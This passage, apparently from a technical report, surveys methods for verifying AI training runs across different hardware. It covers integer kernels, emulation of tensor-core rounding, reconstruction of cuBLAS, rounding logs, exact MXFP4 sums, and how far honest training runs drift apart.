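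Integers leave much more room for improvement. An H100's tensor cores can do almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and OPEN-1B's training used the equivalent of 59 trillion. One reason for the gap is that several parts of the model stayed in BF16 or FP32, including the output layer, which turns the network's final numbers into a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens. This layer holds about a fifth of the weights used in matrix multiplications. If it ran at the same speed as the other layers in BF16, it took roughly a third of each int8 step. In a larger model with the same vocabulary, the output layer would be a smaller share of the work, so int8 should help more.

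Integer arithmetic already lets trained models produce bit-identical results on different hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that does this, including for a large mixture-of-experts model. Training is harder because gradients vary so much in size, and nobody has yet shown that it can run mostly in integers without the kind of loss gap that OPEN-1B had.

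Some evidence also suggests that the first versions of such kernels are far from optimal. In April 2026, Gensyn announced that a new release had cut the overhead of its reproducible mode to a third of its previous level. That release was for running models, not training them, and it also cut the overhead of the ordinary modes by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so part of the gain was unrelated to reproducibility.

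Systems that run every calculation on one type of GPU show how much of the slowdown comes from supporting different chips. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) uses kernels that are both batch-invariant and layout-invariant. In reinforcement learning with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H100s, it took 25% longer than ordinary software. Fixing the order of calculations on tensor cores therefore slows training far less than OPEN-1B's method, which caused a five- to twelvefold slowdown. The two tests used different models and training methods, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

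Nobody has tested cross-hardware training on a model too large for a set-up like OPEN-1B's, in which every GPU processed complete examples and only the gradients had to be added across GPUs. Training larger models often involves splitting individual sums between GPUs in every layer, which would require adding the parts in a fixed order many times per step. At OPEN-1B's best ratio, a large training run that would normally take 60 days would take more than 300, or need at least five times as many GPUs to finish on time. A leading developer seems very unlikely to agree to that.

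Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results. It is building a network in which people sell computing time to strangers, who need a way to check the work. In December 2025 it offered the public a digital token for that network and named deterministic verification as one of the network's features. *Gensyn's Vision*, a description of the company by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lists products for auditable training in the company's plan for the third quarter of 2026. The 12-fold and 7-fold figures are believable because Gensyn has no reason to exaggerate how slow its own software is, but its forecasts of future speed deserve more caution.

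RepOps is also proprietary, which is a problem for a verifier that trusts neither the trainer nor Gensyn. Matching hashes show that two devices did the same calculation, but an auditor who cannot read the kernels cannot be sure that they calculate what the published code describes. The auditor could compare a sample of results with those of ordinary software, or write independent kernels that follow the same rules. RepDL's source code is open, but Microsoft offers it for research only, and it covers only some of PyTorch's functions.

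All of these libraries add overhead to every training step to make results reproducible, even if nobody checks the run. Badash and colleagues shift that overhead to the verifier. The trainer uses tensor cores as usual, and the verifier reproduces their rounding on a CPU.

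## Reconstructing the trainer's rounding on another machine

A verifier can also let the trainer keep its fast kernels and reproduce their arithmetic afterwards. To do so, it must know how the chip adds numbers within a tensor-core instruction, in what order each kernel runs those instructions, and how other operations, such as exponentials, round. Researchers have worked out enough of this to reproduce the forward pass of a small language model bit for bit on a CPU, but there is much less evidence that the approach works for training.

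### Finding out how a tensor core adds

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, a set of tests that reveal how a tensor core rounds, together with a CPU program that copies its behavior. Each test runs one instruction, which multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices and adds the product to a third matrix. Each output number is therefore the sum of 16 products and a running total from the third matrix, 17 terms in all.

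Hawkeye first finds out which terms the chip adds together. It selects some of the 17 terms, gives them large values that cancel out, and sets every other term to 2^−20. It then repeats the calculation with the selected terms set to zero. In exact arithmetic the two results would be equal. On the chip they are equal only if the selected terms cancel before the chip adds any other term to them, because a tiny number is lost when it is added to a very large one.

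An A100 adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight products to the result. If the test selects the first two products, they cancel, but the seven tiny terms in the same group are lost, so the chip returns 8 × 2^−20. With the two products set to zero, it returns 15 × 2^−20, so they do not form a group of their own. If the test selects the running total and the first eight products, the chip returns 8 × 2^−20 whether the selected terms cancel or are set to zero. Badash and colleagues searched all possible selections and found no other group like this on the A100. On the H100, they found that the chip adds all 17 terms at once.

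MMA-Sim, the simulator by Xie and colleagues, needs fewer trials. Each trial sets two terms to large opposite values and all the others to the same tiny value. Dividing the output by the tiny value shows how many terms the chip added after the large pair canceled. With 17 terms, there are only 136 pairs to try, and the counts determine the whole summation tree.

Hawkeye's next test measures precision by adding 1, −1 and a small number 2^−*c*. The output is 2^−*c* if the chip keeps enough bits and 0 if it doesn't. An A100 keeps 2^−24 but loses 2^−25.

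To find the rounding rule, Badash and colleagues replaced the small number with values that lie between two numbers the A100 can keep. The chip turned 1.5 × 2^−24 into 2^−24, and 0.75 × 2^−24 into 0. Rounding to the nearest number would have turned the second value into 2^−24, so the chip must drop the extra bits.

Two more tests examine how the chip represents products before it adds them. A computer normally stores 2.25 as 1.125 × 2^1, but an A100 that computes 1.5 × 1.5 leaves the product as 2.25 × 2^0. The lower exponent lets the chip keep one more bit of the other terms. With subnormal inputs, leaving the product unnormalized has the opposite effect. The product has a larger exponent than necessary, and when the chip aligns the other terms to that exponent, it loses small ones it could have kept.

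### Checking the models with random inputs

Targeted tests find only the features that someone thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated earlier descriptions of tensor cores and compared them with real chips on 100,000 random inputs. An early model of the V100 gave wrong bits 55% of the time. A later one, also based only on targeted tests, was wrong for 22.5% of inputs on the V100, 15.5% on the A100 and 13% on the H100.

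The later model did not account for the unnormalized products. On a V100, adding 2^−23 twice to 2.25 gives a different answer depending on whether the chip computed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5 or as 1 × 2.25. A GitHub user's report revealed another error, which affected only extremely small BF16 and TF32 numbers. After Khattak and Mikaitis corrected both errors, their models matched the chips in every test, including one with 100 million inputs.

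Hawkeye covers the GPU generations of the A100, H100 and L40S, and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8 (E4M3). Badash and colleagues report exact matches for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Their detailed results cover 100,000 random 16-by-16 multiplications, all of which matched. They ran their own simple kernels on the GPU, so these tests show that Hawkeye reproduces the chip's instruction correctly, but not that it reproduces a commercial library.

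Other groups' results support the models. Khattak and Mikaitis found the same lower limits on exponents as Hawkeye, 2^−132 on the A100 and 2^−133 on the H100. Xie and colleagues tested every instruction on ten GPU generations with more than a million random inputs each. Khattak and colleagues have since added AMD chips to their set of models. Nobody can test every case, because a sum of just 16 FP8 products has about 10^77 possible inputs, but several independent models that agree bit for bit are unlikely to share an error.

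To reproduce the trainer's rounding, a verifier has to know which GPU the trainer used, which instruction the kernel used, and the order in which the kernel combined the results. Badash and colleagues write that the verifier needs to know only the GPU, which is too optimistic even for a single multiplication. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one H100 instruction converts FP8 inputs to FP16 before multiplying them, while the chip's native FP8 instruction does not and keeps far fewer bits.

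### From one instruction to a whole model

Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that runs on a CPU and reproduces the forward pass of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters. It copies the tensor cores' aligned integer sums, following the published models of that arithmetic.

For exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots, Cankaya fed the GPU's special units every possible input and saved the outputs. The table for exponentials covers all 32-bit inputs and takes 4 GB. With these tables, the verifier doesn't need a GPU during the check.

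The emulator must also copy many details of the software. It adds the *K* products of a sum in the same order as each kernel, because the size of the running total determines how many bits of the next group are kept. It rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes BF16 numbers to main memory. It reproduces the version-dependent pattern in which PyTorch's normalization kernel exchanges numbers between threads, and it multiplies by a reciprocal where the compiler has replaced a division. The emulator also has to match NVIDIA's math library for sines and cosines instead of using the CPU's.

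Cankaya first copied CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library for matrix multiplication. With it, the emulator reproduced the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, bit for bit on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the block produced about 373 million intermediate numbers. On an A100, the emulator also matched all 71 million numbers compared in an attention block with 4,000 tokens, and the full 36-layer forward pass for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

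PyTorch normally uses the closed-source library cuBLAS instead, which sometimes adds numbers in a different order. When the emulator followed CUTLASS but the model ran on cuBLAS, 42% of the feed-forward block's outputs differed on an L40 with 256 tokens, and 17% with 8,000 tokens. On an H100 with 256 tokens, only 0.09% differed. The differences were usually one or two units in the last place.

To reproduce cuBLAS's rounding, Cankaya queried the library for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and assigned each kernel to one of four summation orders. The choices followed no obvious pattern, so they had to be cataloged, but a catalog of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only a few megabytes. With the catalog, the emulator matched cuBLAS at every tested length on an A100 and an L40S, and from 250 tokens upward on an H100. At 100 tokens on the H100, 37.9% of the outputs of one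 matrix multiplication still differed, because cuBLAS had used a kernel from a closed family called nvjet, whose summation order Cankaya had not worked out. These tests did not include the L40.

### Copying a closed library at GPU speed

Yang and colleagues reconstructed cuBLAS as GPU kernels, written in Triton, that return the same bits. The cuBLAS interface names the algorithm it will use but omits details that affect rounding, such as where it splits a sum and what format it stores the parts in. The researchers recovered these details by observing which kernels the library launched and by probing its sums with large numbers that cancel.

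The number of possible matrix shapes is unlimited, but the library has a finite number of algorithm settings, so Yang and colleagues needed one description per setting. They collected these descriptions in a table for each combination of GPU generation and library generation, then compared their kernels with cuBLAS on random shapes.

| GPU | Formats | Shapes tested | Bit-identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
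| GB300 | FP16 | 110,813 | 99.95% |
| GB300 | FP8 | 42,793 | 99.93% |
| GB200 | FP16 and FP8 | 626,522 | 99.81% |
| H100 | FP16 and FP8 | 648,720 | 99.82% |

All the mismatches came from a bug in cuBLAS. For one sum of 8,648 products on a GB300, version 13.1 of the library assigns 960 products to each of nine thread blocks, so it adds only 8,640 and omits the last eight. A verifier who wants identical bits has to omit the same eight, which is possible because Yang and colleagues found a rule that predicted every such loss in over 1.5 million multiplications per library version on the H100. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication does not use the faulty algorithm.

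These kernels reach more than half the speed of cuBLAS on large multiplications, so reproducing another program's rounding need not be slow. But they ran on the same type of GPU as the library whose rounding they reproduced, and the tensor cores did most of the rounding. On a different type of GPU, they would return the same bits only if its tensor cores add the same way.

Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200's tensor cores add in the same way as the H100's for FP16 and BF16, and that the L40S's match the A100's. A verifier with B200s might therefore be able to reproduce an H100's matrix multiplications at close to full speed, and use lookup tables for exponentials and similar functions. Yang and colleagues did not have the resources to test their kernels across machines. If the tensor cores add differently, the verifier's GPU would have to imitate the trainer's chip with ordinary integer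 instructions, which Badash and colleagues leave to future work.

### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

Rounding differences can also act as fingerprints that help a verifier identify the hardware and software behind a result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) credits Schlögl and colleagues with finding the first such fingerprints in 2021. They used inputs on the border between two classes, such as a picture that a network labels a cat on one chip and a dog on another. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses small numerical deviations to identify the GPU, the attention software and the program that runs a language model.

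A fingerprint usually matches several combinations of GPU and software. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists fingerprints for many NVIDIA GPUs. An L40S and an RTX 6000 Ada running the same software had identical fingerprints, although an A40's fingerprint changed after an upgrade of PyTorch and CUDA.

Cankaya measured how well a verifier without an emulator can recognize a set-up by repeating A100 calculations on an H100, or the reverse. When the models read a prompt, using a different attention method changed the results 10.5 times as much as the change of chip alone, and using a different 4-bit weight format changed them 26.7 times as much. For batch size and tensor parallelism, the ratios were only 1.08 and 0.90, too small to detect. Exact emulation removes the difference between chips, so the verifier can detect a wrong batch size wherever it changes even one bit.

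A matching fingerprint does not prove which chip did the work, because a trainer could use an emulator to produce the same bits as another chip. Emulation on a CPU would be far too slow for a large run, but it might be fast enough between GPUs whose tensor cores add identically.

### Whether the trainer really avoids all overhead

Badash and colleagues describe checks against a CPU that add essentially no overhead, and Cankaya's title refers to verification without performance tradeoffs. Both claims depend on conditions that are easier to meet when running a model than when training one.

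The trainer has to describe its set-up correctly. A dishonest trainer would rarely gain by lying about it, because the emulated result would not match. A more likely problem is that an honest trainer leaves out a detail and fails the check. Yang and colleagues warn that NVIDIA's assembler, which produces the final machine code, may regroup additions. If a program ships without machine code, the GPU driver assembles it on the trainer's machine, so a driver update can change the bits of the result. The verifier could try several plausible configurations, since a forged result would be very unlikely to match any of them. Trainers who write their own kernels, as DeepSeek's developers did, would have to share them with the verifier or the trusted facility.

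Kernels must also avoid atomic additions, because no emulator can reproduce their order. Cankaya notes that the default backward pass of attention uses them, as do some normalization kernels when adding up weight gradients. The trainer has to replace these kernels with deterministic ones, which typically slows training by a few percent or less. Only inference with suitable kernels has no overhead.

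Closed libraries are a continuing problem because each update can change the order of additions. For example, in a test of 12,282 shapes on a GB300, version 12.8.5 met the conditions for the cuBLAS bug on 309 shapes, and version 13.1.1 met them on 193 others. Software can run most of the tests on a new chip, but under Khattak and Mikaitis's method an expert must still interpret the mismatches and correct the model. An agreement could restrict trainers to library versions that someone has already reconstructed, or to open libraries such as CUTLASS. Trainers might then have to wait for upgrades or give up some speed.

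The largest uncertainty is whether the emulation is fast enough for a verifier to use. Hawkeye took 41–53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, a consumer processor. At its rated speed, an H100 would do the same multiplication in BF16 in about 0.14 milliseconds, roughly 350,000 times as fast. One training step of OPEN-1B, with 4.7 million tokens, would take Hawkeye about six months on the M4 Pro. Badash and colleagues had not optimized Hawkeye, and they argue that an auditor can tolerate slow checks because it has to do each one only once.

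Cankaya estimates how long the emulator would take to check inference but reports no measured running time. The estimate assumes a sample of 3,200 texts, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A sample that size would have a 96% chance of catching a trainer who misreports 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would take about three 192-core server CPUs a full day, and Cankaya expects emulation to multiply this by at least ten. Even at a tenfold slowdown, each CPU would have to emulate about 1.6 trillion operations per second, some 570 times Hawkeye's measured speed. More cores and better code would close part of that gap, but the estimate remains untested.

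Training is harder to sample than inference because the weights after a training step depend on every example in the batch, while a verifier can check one generated text by itself. CPU emulation would be more useful at the end of a dispute. An auditor with the trainer's type of GPU could repeat the segment at full speed, and the dispute search that Arun and colleagues describe would narrow any disagreement to one operation. A judge without a GPU could then emulate that operation, which would take less than a minute for a matrix multiplication of the size Hawkeye timed.

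### How much of a training step researchers have reproduced

Cankaya's emulator covers only the forward pass. The backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications on the same tensor cores, so the same models of the chip should apply. Each multiplication in the forward pass usually leads to two in the backward pass, one of which adds up contributions from all the tokens in a batch. These sums can be very long, but Yang and colleagues tested sums of up to 300,000 products. A verifier could therefore probably reproduce the backward pass, although neither group tested a complete one.

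Reconstructing the rounding in attention is less certain to work. The backward pass uses different kernels from the forward pass, so a verifier would have to work out their summation order separately. Badash and colleagues leave attention to future work, and Yang and colleagues describe its summation order only in theory.

The optimizer should be easier to reproduce, because Adam updates each weight separately with a few basic operations. But many trainers limit the overall size of the gradient, which requires a sum over all the weights, so the verifier would also have to copy the order of that sum.

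Cankaya did not emulate sums between GPUs either. OPEN-1B shows that a single device can reproduce these sums if the trainer's software fixes their order. With NVIDIA's standard communication library, the verifier would also need to know how the library arranged the sums on the trainer's cluster.

Most leading models use a mixture of experts, which the emulator does not yet support. Cankaya read the code of one such Qwen3 model and found only types of arithmetic that the emulator already supports, which is encouraging but does not replace a test. A verifier needs all these parts to be exact at once, because one wrong bit in a gradient can spread to most of the weights within a few steps.

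## Recording rounding decisions for the auditor to follow

A verifier who reconstructs the trainer's rounding must know how the trainer's chip and libraries add numbers. Srivastava and colleagues remove this requirement by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions. The trainer computes each layer in higher precision than the finished model needs, rounds the result, and logs the direction wherever another GPU might round the other way. The verifier, whom they call the auditor, can then follow the log on a different GPU and get the same bits. The method worked on two small models in 2024, but a large training run would produce an enormous log, and the extra precision would slow the run considerably.

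### Why rounding alone fails

In these experiments, the trainer calculates in FP64, a 64-bit format with 53 bits of precision, and rounds each layer's output to FP32, which has 24. If the auditor's GPU adds the same numbers in a different order, its FP64 result usually differs only in the last few bits. Rounding to FP32 removes the difference, so both parties pass identical numbers to the next layer. They round the gradients in the backward pass the same way.

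The method fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the midpoint between two neighboring FP32 numbers. The number line below labels two such neighbors 0 and 1, so one unit is one FP32 step. T marks the trainer's result, 0.47, and A marks the auditor's, 0.53.

```
0                            0.5                            1
|-----------------------------|-----------------------------|
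                            T   A
```

T rounds to 0 and A rounds to 1, so rounding turns a difference of 0.06 steps into a whole step. Real results are usually much closer together than this, but a training step rounds so many numbers that a few pairs of results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When Srivastava and colleagues trained in FP64 and rounded to FP32 without logging the rounding decisions, the models trained on different GPUs still diverged.

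### When the auditor should copy the trainer

The trainer could log whether it rounded each number up or down, but an auditor that always copied the direction would make new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 0.97 and the auditor gets 1.03. The trainer rounds up to 1, and the auditor should round down to 1. If the auditor copied "up", it would get 2.

The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its result is farther than a threshold τ from the FP32 number it rounds to. Otherwise it logs "ignore". The auditor rounds to the nearest number unless the log gives the opposite direction. This table uses a threshold of 0.25 steps.

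| Trainer's result | Log entry | Auditor's result | Nearest number for the auditor | Number the auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | down | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.97 | ignore | 1.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | down | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row needs a correction. Let *d* be the largest difference between two GPUs' results for the same calculation, and ε the distance between neighboring numbers after rounding. Srivastava and colleagues give two conditions:

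*d* < ε and *d* < 2τ

The first keeps the two results within one step of each other. The second prevents them from lying on opposite sides of the same FP32 number when both are more than τ away from it.

The published correction rule needs slightly stricter limits, because it does not check how far the auditor's own result is from the nearest FP32 number. With a threshold of 0.25, suppose the trainer gets 1.3 and the auditor 0.9. The difference of 0.4 meets both conditions. The trainer rounds to 1 and logs "down". The auditor would also have rounded to 1, but by going up, so it follows the log and gets 0. The rule always works if

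*d* < τ < ε/2 − *d*.

The left side makes the trainer log "ignore" whenever the auditor might approach the same FP32 number from the opposite direction. The right side makes the trainer log a direction whenever the auditor's result might lie across the midpoint. Both can hold only if *d* is less than a quarter of a step, as Srivastava and colleagues assume.

To set the thresholds, they ran each type of layer on random inputs on different GPUs, collected the results that rounded differently, and looked for the largest threshold that would still have logged them all. That threshold was 0.305 steps for a convolution (an operation common in image networks), 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.499 for normalization. If results fall evenly between FP32 numbers, the trainer logs a direction for 39% of the convolution's outputs, 7% of the linear layer's and 0.2% of the normalized ones. The rest are "ignore"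 entries, and long runs of them are easy to compress.

### Two small models on three GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues trained a 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 from scratch on 50,000 small images and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, the Titan Xp, RTX 2080 Ti and A40, the newest of which dates from 2020. With the rounding log, every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical FP32 weights. Srivastava and colleagues left training on several GPUs at once to future work.

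Dropout needed a separate fix, because PyTorch's random numbers depended on the GPU even with the same seed. Lists of up to 40,960 numbers matched on all the GPUs tested, but longer ones did not. The fix was to generate long lists in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers.

The auditor rarely needed the log. It made an average of 25 corrections per training step for ResNet-50, out of about 456 million entries, and 21 for GPT-2, out of about 92 million. Corrections were rare because the GPUs' results were usually very close. If results fall evenly between FP32 numbers, the chance that a midpoint separates two of them equals the distance between them divided by the gap between adjacent FP32 numbers. For GPT-2, the average distance was therefore about a four-millionth of that gap, while the method has to allow for almost a quarter of it.

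Coarser rounding reduces the number of corrections, because each bit removed from the mantissa doubles the gap between rounded values. ResNet-50 averaged about 12, 5 and 4 corrections per training step with one, two and three bits removed, and zero with four. GPT-2 averaged zero with five bits removed. Removing six bits had little effect on the models' test loss but made training slower. A trainer may still need the log even when the average is zero, because one missed correction in a run of many thousands of steps would make the later hashes differ.

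### What the reported slowdown leaves out

The table shows how long one training step took.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without rounding or writing to disk | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer | 28 s (1.2 times) | 11 s (1.4 times) |
| Auditor | 31 s (1.3 times) | 13.5 s (1.7 times) |

Srivastava and colleagues do not state the precision of the baseline in the first row, but it was probably FP64. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so each 512-token step of GPT-2 needs roughly 0.36 trillion operations. At peak speed, each of the three GPUs can do at least 12 trillion operations per second in FP32, but only about 0.4 to 0.6 trillion in FP64. A step would then take at most 0.03 seconds in FP32 and 0.6 to 1 second in FP64. The baseline's eight seconds is slow even for FP64 and would be very hard to explain for FP32.

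If the baseline was FP64, the ratios cover only the rounding and logging, not the switch to FP64, which adds far more overhead on these GPUs. Arun and colleagues compare the trainer's 1.2 to 1.4 with about 1.6 for their own library, but they measured the library against ordinary FP32 training, so the comparison probably favors the logging approach.

The method is still much faster than a cryptographic proof. Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds to train and audit one step of VGG-11, another image network, while a zero-knowledge proof was reported to take 22 minutes. The advantage of a zero-knowledge proof is that it shows a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so no auditor needs access to the data and weights.

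For large language models, FP64 training should be compared with 16-bit or 8-bit training. An H100 can do at most about 67 trillion FP64 operations per second, a fifteenth of its BF16 speed. A trainer switching from BF16 to FP64 could therefore lose more speed than OPEN-1B's developers lost by using reproducible kernels.

A trainer might avoid this by applying the same method at lower precision. Kernels already add BF16 products in FP32 and usually round the total to BF16, so the trainer could log that last rounding without using slower arithmetic. But FP32 has only 16 more bits of precision than BF16, while FP64 has 29 more than FP32. Differences between GPUs would therefore be about 2^13, or 8,000, times larger relative to the rounding step. By that rough estimate, 21 corrections per training step would become about 170,000, and more differences would exceed the limit of a quarter of a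 rounding step. Srivastava and colleagues mention FP32 arithmetic for a 16-bit model as an example but report no test of it.

### A log of hundreds of petabytes

A log entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations and fit into one byte. This reduced the GPT-2 log from 92 MB per step to 22 MB. Zip compression cut it to 20 MB, or 18 MB with coarser rounding. The ResNet-50 log shrank from 456 MB to 91–96 MB.

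A log of 18 MB for 512 tokens is about 35 KB per token. At that rate, training even a model as small as this GPT-2 on ten trillion tokens would produce about 350 petabytes of log. (Arun and colleagues attribute the 18 MB to the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but that version would need a larger log.) The log grows with the number of values each layer outputs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers with a width of 8,192, compared with 12 layers and a width of 768 here, so its log would probably exceed 10 exabytes.

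Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take 2.78 GB per step, over 140 times as much as the log. But a trainer doesn't need to save them that often. Saving one checkpoint every 150 steps would take about as much space as the log.

Su and colleagues compared the log with their own method, which accepts small differences in gradients, for a million-step fine-tuning job that changes only one matrix in Qwen3-4B. The trainer would still have to log the outputs of the whole model. By their calculation, the log would take 1,149 times as much storage as their method and add 4.75 times as much verification overhead. The storage gap is so large mainly because their method keeps data only every 2,000 steps. If it kept data for every step, it would need 90.6 TiB, more than the roughly 52 TiB their figures imply for the log.

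The trainer could also avoid storing most of the log by regenerating it only for the segments the verifier selects. This relies on repeated runs giving identical results, which Srivastava and colleagues found when they used the same type of GPU. The published checkpoint hashes would still commit the trainer to its original results. If the verifier selected 29 of 1,024 segments, the log would shrink from 350 petabytes to about 10. The trainer would still have to use the higher precision throughout the run.

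In principle, the log would need less than 100 bytes per step to record the positions and directions of 21 corrections. But the trainer would have to repeat the calculation on the auditor's type of GPU to find those corrections in advance.

### Could a trainer cheat through the log?

An auditor who follows the trainer's rounding gives the trainer some influence over the final model. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use. Such a trainer could find the *n* results that the auditor would accept whether rounded up or down, work out the 2^*n* possible models, and submit the one it prefers.

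They reply that the trainer can choose only among models that the agreed data, code and settings could produce, so it cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor. Honest training also needs few corrections, which leaves the trainer little choice. In their tests, rounding differences changed the weights far less than a different data order did, so they argue that a client who would accept any random data order would probably accept any of these models.

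The published rule does not fully support the first part of this reply. If the auditor gets 0.95 and the log records "down", the auditor uses 0, which no honest GPU would return. A careful auditor would add two checks that take little compute. It would reject log entries that contradict a result far from a midpoint, and it would treat an unusually large number of corrections as a sign of cheating.

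The comparison with data order is less reassuring between rival states. A carefully chosen order can hide a forgery, so a model is not harmless merely because some data order could have produced it. The measured differences also came from honest rounding, and Srivastava and colleagues leave open how far a trainer could steer the model by choosing rounding directions.

### The limit on differences between GPUs

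Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs stay in the extra bits. The quarter-step limit is based on experiments with a few types of layer and GPU, and it could fail where large positive and negative terms cancel. By the usual worst-case formula, two GPUs that add the same 4,096 numbers in FP64 can differ by at most about 2^−40 of the sum of the numbers' absolute values. This difference is less than a quarter of an FP32 step unless cancellation makes the total smaller than about 1/16,000 of that sum. Even then, the limit would often hold in practice.

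If a difference did exceed the limit, the auditor would probably round one number differently, and an honest trainer would fail the check.

### Exact sums instead of a log

Later work has mostly tried to avoid the log instead of shrinking it. Yao and colleagues say the log slows computation and takes engineering work, so they accept results within error bounds. Boneh, one of the log's inventors, later developed the Hawkeye emulator with Badash and colleagues.

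*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the boundary problem itself. Two GPUs round a number differently only if their results already differ before rounding. If both compute the exact sum and round it once, they get the same number whatever the chip or the order of additions.

Exact sums are practical in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Ignoring the scale and the sign, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each is a whole number of halves, up to 12, so the product of two is a whole number of quarters, up to 144. FP32 adds whole numbers exactly as long as no total reaches 2^24, about 16.8 million, so if all blocks have the same scale, any sum of up to 116,508 products is exact. If the scales differ, the smallest one sets the unit, so numbers in other blocks count as larger whole numbers and the total can reach the limit sooner.

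CertiSum checks this limit during training. As it converts each row of a matrix to MXFP4, it records the row's largest absolute value and the sum of its absolute values. Multiplying one row's sum by the other row's largest value gives an upper bound on the combined size of their products. If this bound is below 2^24 and the numbers are within FP32's range, the GPU's ordinary result is exact. Otherwise, CertiSum tries tighter bounds, and if those fail too, it recomputes the sum exactly.

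On web text, 99.2% of the matrix multiplication outputs needed no more than FP32's 24 bits. Attention and most weight gradients rarely pass the check, so CertiSum sends them straight to slower, exact kernels. These kernels do 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states matched. In another test, on AMD GPUs only, the results stayed the same when they changed the number or layout of the GPUs four times during a run. With larger inputs, a training step took 12–61% longer than with ordinary MXFP4 kernels, but no longer than in BF16. Training on computer code took 16–22% longer per step than training on web text, mainly because of the checks and exact sums.

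This approach adds far less overhead than OPEN-1B's method and needs no log, but the tests were short and used at most four GPUs. It also depends on numbers with very few bits. Rhyner and colleagues expect fewer sums to pass the check in 8-bit formats, which would leave more work for the slower kernels. A trainer who keeps using BF16 cannot yet get exact sums with so little overhead.

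## How far honest runs drift apart

If the trainer uses ordinary kernels and the verifier cannot reproduce their rounding, the two will get different weights even when both are honest. The size of the difference depends mainly on how many steps the verifier repeats. Two honest runs of a one-billion-parameter language model differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after a hundred. After 3% of their training, two runs of a smaller model were already about four fifths as far apart as unrelated models. Short segments are therefore much easier to check than whole runs.

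### What one step does to a difference

Suppose two runs use the same data and settings, and let *d*(*t*) be the difference between their weights before step *t*. In plain gradient descent, each run multiplies its gradient by the learning rate *η*, which sets the size of the step, and subtracts the result from its weights. The runs subtract slightly different amounts for two reasons. Their GPUs round differently, which adds a fresh difference *e*(*t*). They also compute their gradients at slightly different weights, which changes the gradient by about *H* × *d*(*t*). Here *H* is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which gives the rate at which each part of the gradient changes with each weight. Together this gives

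*d*(*t* + 1) = (*I* − *ηH*)*d*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *d*(*t*) unchanged.

Along a direction with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by 1 − *ηh*, where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose *η* is 0.1. If *h* is 5, the loss curves upward like a valley, and the run farther up the side moves down more, so the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.5. If *h* is 25, the valley is so steep that the runs overshoot the bottom. The factor is −1.5, so the difference changes sign and grows by half. If *h* is −0.1, the loss curves downward like a hilltop, and the difference grows by a factor of 1.01 per step.

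Differences thus shrink along directions where *ηh* is between 0 and 2, and grow where it is negative or above 2. A large network has billions of directions, and growth along a few eventually outweighs shrinkage along the rest. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) derives the same formula for a single change to the weights, without the fresh term *e*(*t*). The formula holds only while the runs are close together, and *H* changes from step to step.

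### Why ten steps are easier to check than a thousand

Suppose rounding adds a fresh difference of *e* = 10^−7 at every step, always in the same direction, and existing differences grow by a fraction *r* per step. After *n* steps the total is

*d* = *e* × ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1)/*r*.

The table gives the result for 1% growth per step, no growth (where the total is *n* × *e*), and 1% shrinkage per step.

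| Existing difference, per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1% | 0.96 × 10^−6 | 6.3 × 10^−6 | 0.00001 |
| Stays the same | 1.00 × 10^−6 | 10 × 10^−6 | 0.0001 |
| Grows by 1% | 1.05 × 10^−6 | 17 × 10^−6 | 0.21 |

With 1% growth per step, the difference after 1,000 steps is about 200,000 times the difference after 10. The three cases are within 10% of one another after 10 steps, so the verifier needs to know little about the curvature to judge a run that short. After 1,000 steps they are thousands of times apart, and the verifier would need to know the growth rate.

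The verifier can still cover all 1,000 steps by checking 100 segments of ten steps, each starting from the trainer's checkpoint. Loading that checkpoint resets *d* to zero, because the verifier starts with all the rounding error the trainer has accumulated. In the example, an honest trainer would differ from the verifier by about 10^−6 at the end of each segment. The total computation is the same, and the verifier can run the segments in parallel or check only a sample. A dishonest trainer could still hide a small change within the difference that the verifier accepts in each segment.

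### Adaptive optimizers and low-precision weights

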